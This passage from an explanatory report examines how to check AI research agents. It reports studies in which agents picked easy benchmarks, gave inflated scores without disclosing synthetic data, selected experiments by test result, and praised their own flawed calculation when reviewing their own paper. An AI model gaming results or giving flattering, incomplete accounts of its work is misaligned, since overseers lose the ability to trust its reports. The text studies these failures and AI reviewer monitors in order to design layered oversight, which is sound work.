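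Each system had to pick 4 of 20 benchmark datasets to test its method on. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82 percent of its selections, regardless of the list's order. The AI Scientist v2 made 18 percent of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels. That share rose to 47 percent when it could see the best earlier score for each dataset.

**Data leakage.** A system that trains on its test data gets an inflated score. To detect this, Luo and colleagues secretly mislabeled 20 or 30 percent of the test examples, so a method that had not trained on them could score only about 80 or 70 percent. Neither system trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 percent in three of its 20 runs. In those runs it had used part of the data or data it had generated itself, and the finished papers did not always disclose this.

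**Misuse of metrics.** The systems could report two equally valid measures of accuracy, and the wrong labels lowered one more than the other. Neither system seemed to choose the measure that made its results look better. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first. It reported only the first measure in all 20 runs with one order, and both measures in 17 of 20 runs with the other.

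**Selective reporting.** The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both score several candidate experiments and continue with the best one. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidates, then reversed the test scores so the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 49 percent of 200 trials, compared with none before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1 to 10 percent. Choosing by test score makes the final figure too high, for the same reason that the best of 20 agent versions looks better than it is.

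Luo and colleagues then tested how well a reviewer could detect these faults. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged 200 projects for each kind of fault, half of them faulty. Given only the paper, it was right 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74 percent of the time, catching 78 percent of the faulty projects and wrongly flagging 30 percent of the sound ones. Leakage and misuse of metrics were too rare in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted examples by hand and edited the logs to match. Inserted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

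Suppose 5 of the gene laboratory's 50 runs are faulty, and a reviewer with these rates reads every log. It will flag about 17 runs, including 4 of the 5 faulty ones. An expert who reads those 17 will find the 4, while an expert who reads 17 runs at random will find fewer than 2 on average. If the reviewer read only the paper, its flags would be almost worthless, because it would flag about the same share of sound and faulty runs.

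Shah presented the findings at a conference on research integrity. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* quotes Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, calling the core findings "worth taking seriously". Jeff Clune, a developer of The AI Scientist v2, said that he and his colleagues don't advocate publishing its output as is. NDTV also reports that the agents "fabricated results", which is a stronger claim than the paper's account of undisclosed synthetic data.

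Both systems ran on models that are now old, and later evidence is mixed. *Beyond the Text* found seven cases of leakage in its 96 repositories, whereas Luo and colleagues had to insert that fault by hand. But the two agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied started with more marketable claims and gave them up as the evidence came in.

### Agents that check agents

Lotz and Wenzel consider the traces of complex agents too long for human review, so another model will usually read them. That model should read the commands and their output, because a model's explanation of its steps doesn't reliably reflect how it reached the result.

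Reviewers that can run code find more flaws than reviewers that only read. Times Higher Education reports on a study in which 936 AI agents produced 936 studies in twelve weeks, mostly about language models. One of the participating laboratories set up a journal for this work, where running the code and data exposed flaws that text-only AI review had missed. The article gives no count of these flaws. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), papers by three coding agents all scored lower when the review included the code and logs.

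The reviewer's instructions affect what it looks for. In the *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* study, the reviewer without special guidance found the silent coding errors described earlier, while reviewers given guidance on statistical method focused on gaps in the method instead. A laboratory that can run two reviews should give the reviewers different instructions.

The main worry is that the reviewer shares the blind spots of the agent it reviews, as two agents can when they write the same analysis separately. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found the same problem among human programmers in a 1986 experiment, where programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain.

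*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which an agent reviewed its own paper. The agent had calculated an experiment's *power*, the chance of detecting a real effect. Its code counted a factor of 6 twice, which raised the result to 23 percent, while the standard method gives about 8 to 14 percent. In its review, the agent called this calculation "the most publishable insight in the paper" and said the weakest point was an interpretation it had already hedged.

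Besides using a different model, the laboratory can withhold the agent's report until the reviewer has assessed the code independently. Eulig warns that a reviewer that judges only the stated reasoning can endorse a coherent but wrong argument. For the gene agent, the laboratory could give the reviewer the contract, the script and the data, and require it to write down which dishes the script compares before it sees the gene list. A program can then check that answer against the sample sheet.

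In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) told groups of agents to make progress in several areas of theoretical and applied science, and had a fresh agent review every result. They found no major scientific error in the part they have checked themselves. But they estimate that checking everything would take them months, so it is too early to know how much the reviewing agents missed.

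### Formal proof

In mathematics, Lean can check every step of a proof, regardless of its length or author. As with the problems translated for Epoch AI, this does not establish that the formal statement is the intended one.

Gusev and Bernal Neira describe the most prominent recent case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had proved that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The work took 88 hours, and writing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17. The proof doesn't address the version without such a force, which is what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem. When Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote their paper, mathematicians were still reviewing the result, which included checking that the Lean statement matches the mathematical claim.

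In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many of them with Lean proofs. A mathematician checking a manuscript with a Lean proof can skip the steps and read only the definitions and the final statement. This is far less work, but it still requires knowledge of the field, because a slightly wrong definition can make a hard theorem easy. Somebody has to check the whole argument in the other manuscripts, and OpenAI acknowledges that they may contain errors.

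Formal proof is of little use in the gene laboratory. It could show that the comparison tool never drops a dish without listing it, but ordinary tests would make that nearly as certain with much less effort. It can't show whether the cells responded to the drug, because that has to be observed in the cells.

### A plan in tiers

The laboratory can apply these checks in order of the resources they require, starting with the least, so that most runs never reach the most demanding ones.

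| Tier | What happens | When | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | The six checks, the tool's checksum, links for all numbers, a rerun on a clean computer | Every run | The stated data and tool produced the reported numbers |
| Second agent | A different model reads the script and log against the contract, and rebuilds the analysis from the written methods | Every run whose list somebody will use | The script probably does what the report says |
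| Human approval | A named person agrees to the next step | Before anything irreversible | Somebody has considered the cost of being wrong |
| Expert review | A biologist or statistician reads the run | Flagged runs, and a few of the others at random | The analysis and the conclusion make sense |

The last row includes random readings because the second agent will miss some faulty runs. These readings also show whether the second agent is getting worse.

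Few steps should require human approval. Lotz and Wenzel cite evidence that people tend to confirm the decisions of automated systems instead of questioning them, and someone who has to approve forty steps a day will probably stop reading. Only a few of the gene agent's steps can't be undone, such as using up the last frozen cells, ordering an expensive reagent, or sending results to people outside the laboratory. The system should block these actions until a person approves them, because the agent may overlook an instruction to ask first. The approval request should show any failed or skipped checks as well as the gene list.

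That leaves the biologist with questions that no lower tier can answer, such as whether the solvent might explain the response or whether a surprising gene deserves a week at the bench. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46 percent of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that saved time checking the output. If the biologist spends her checking time counting rows and looking up numbers, she is doing work that a program does better.
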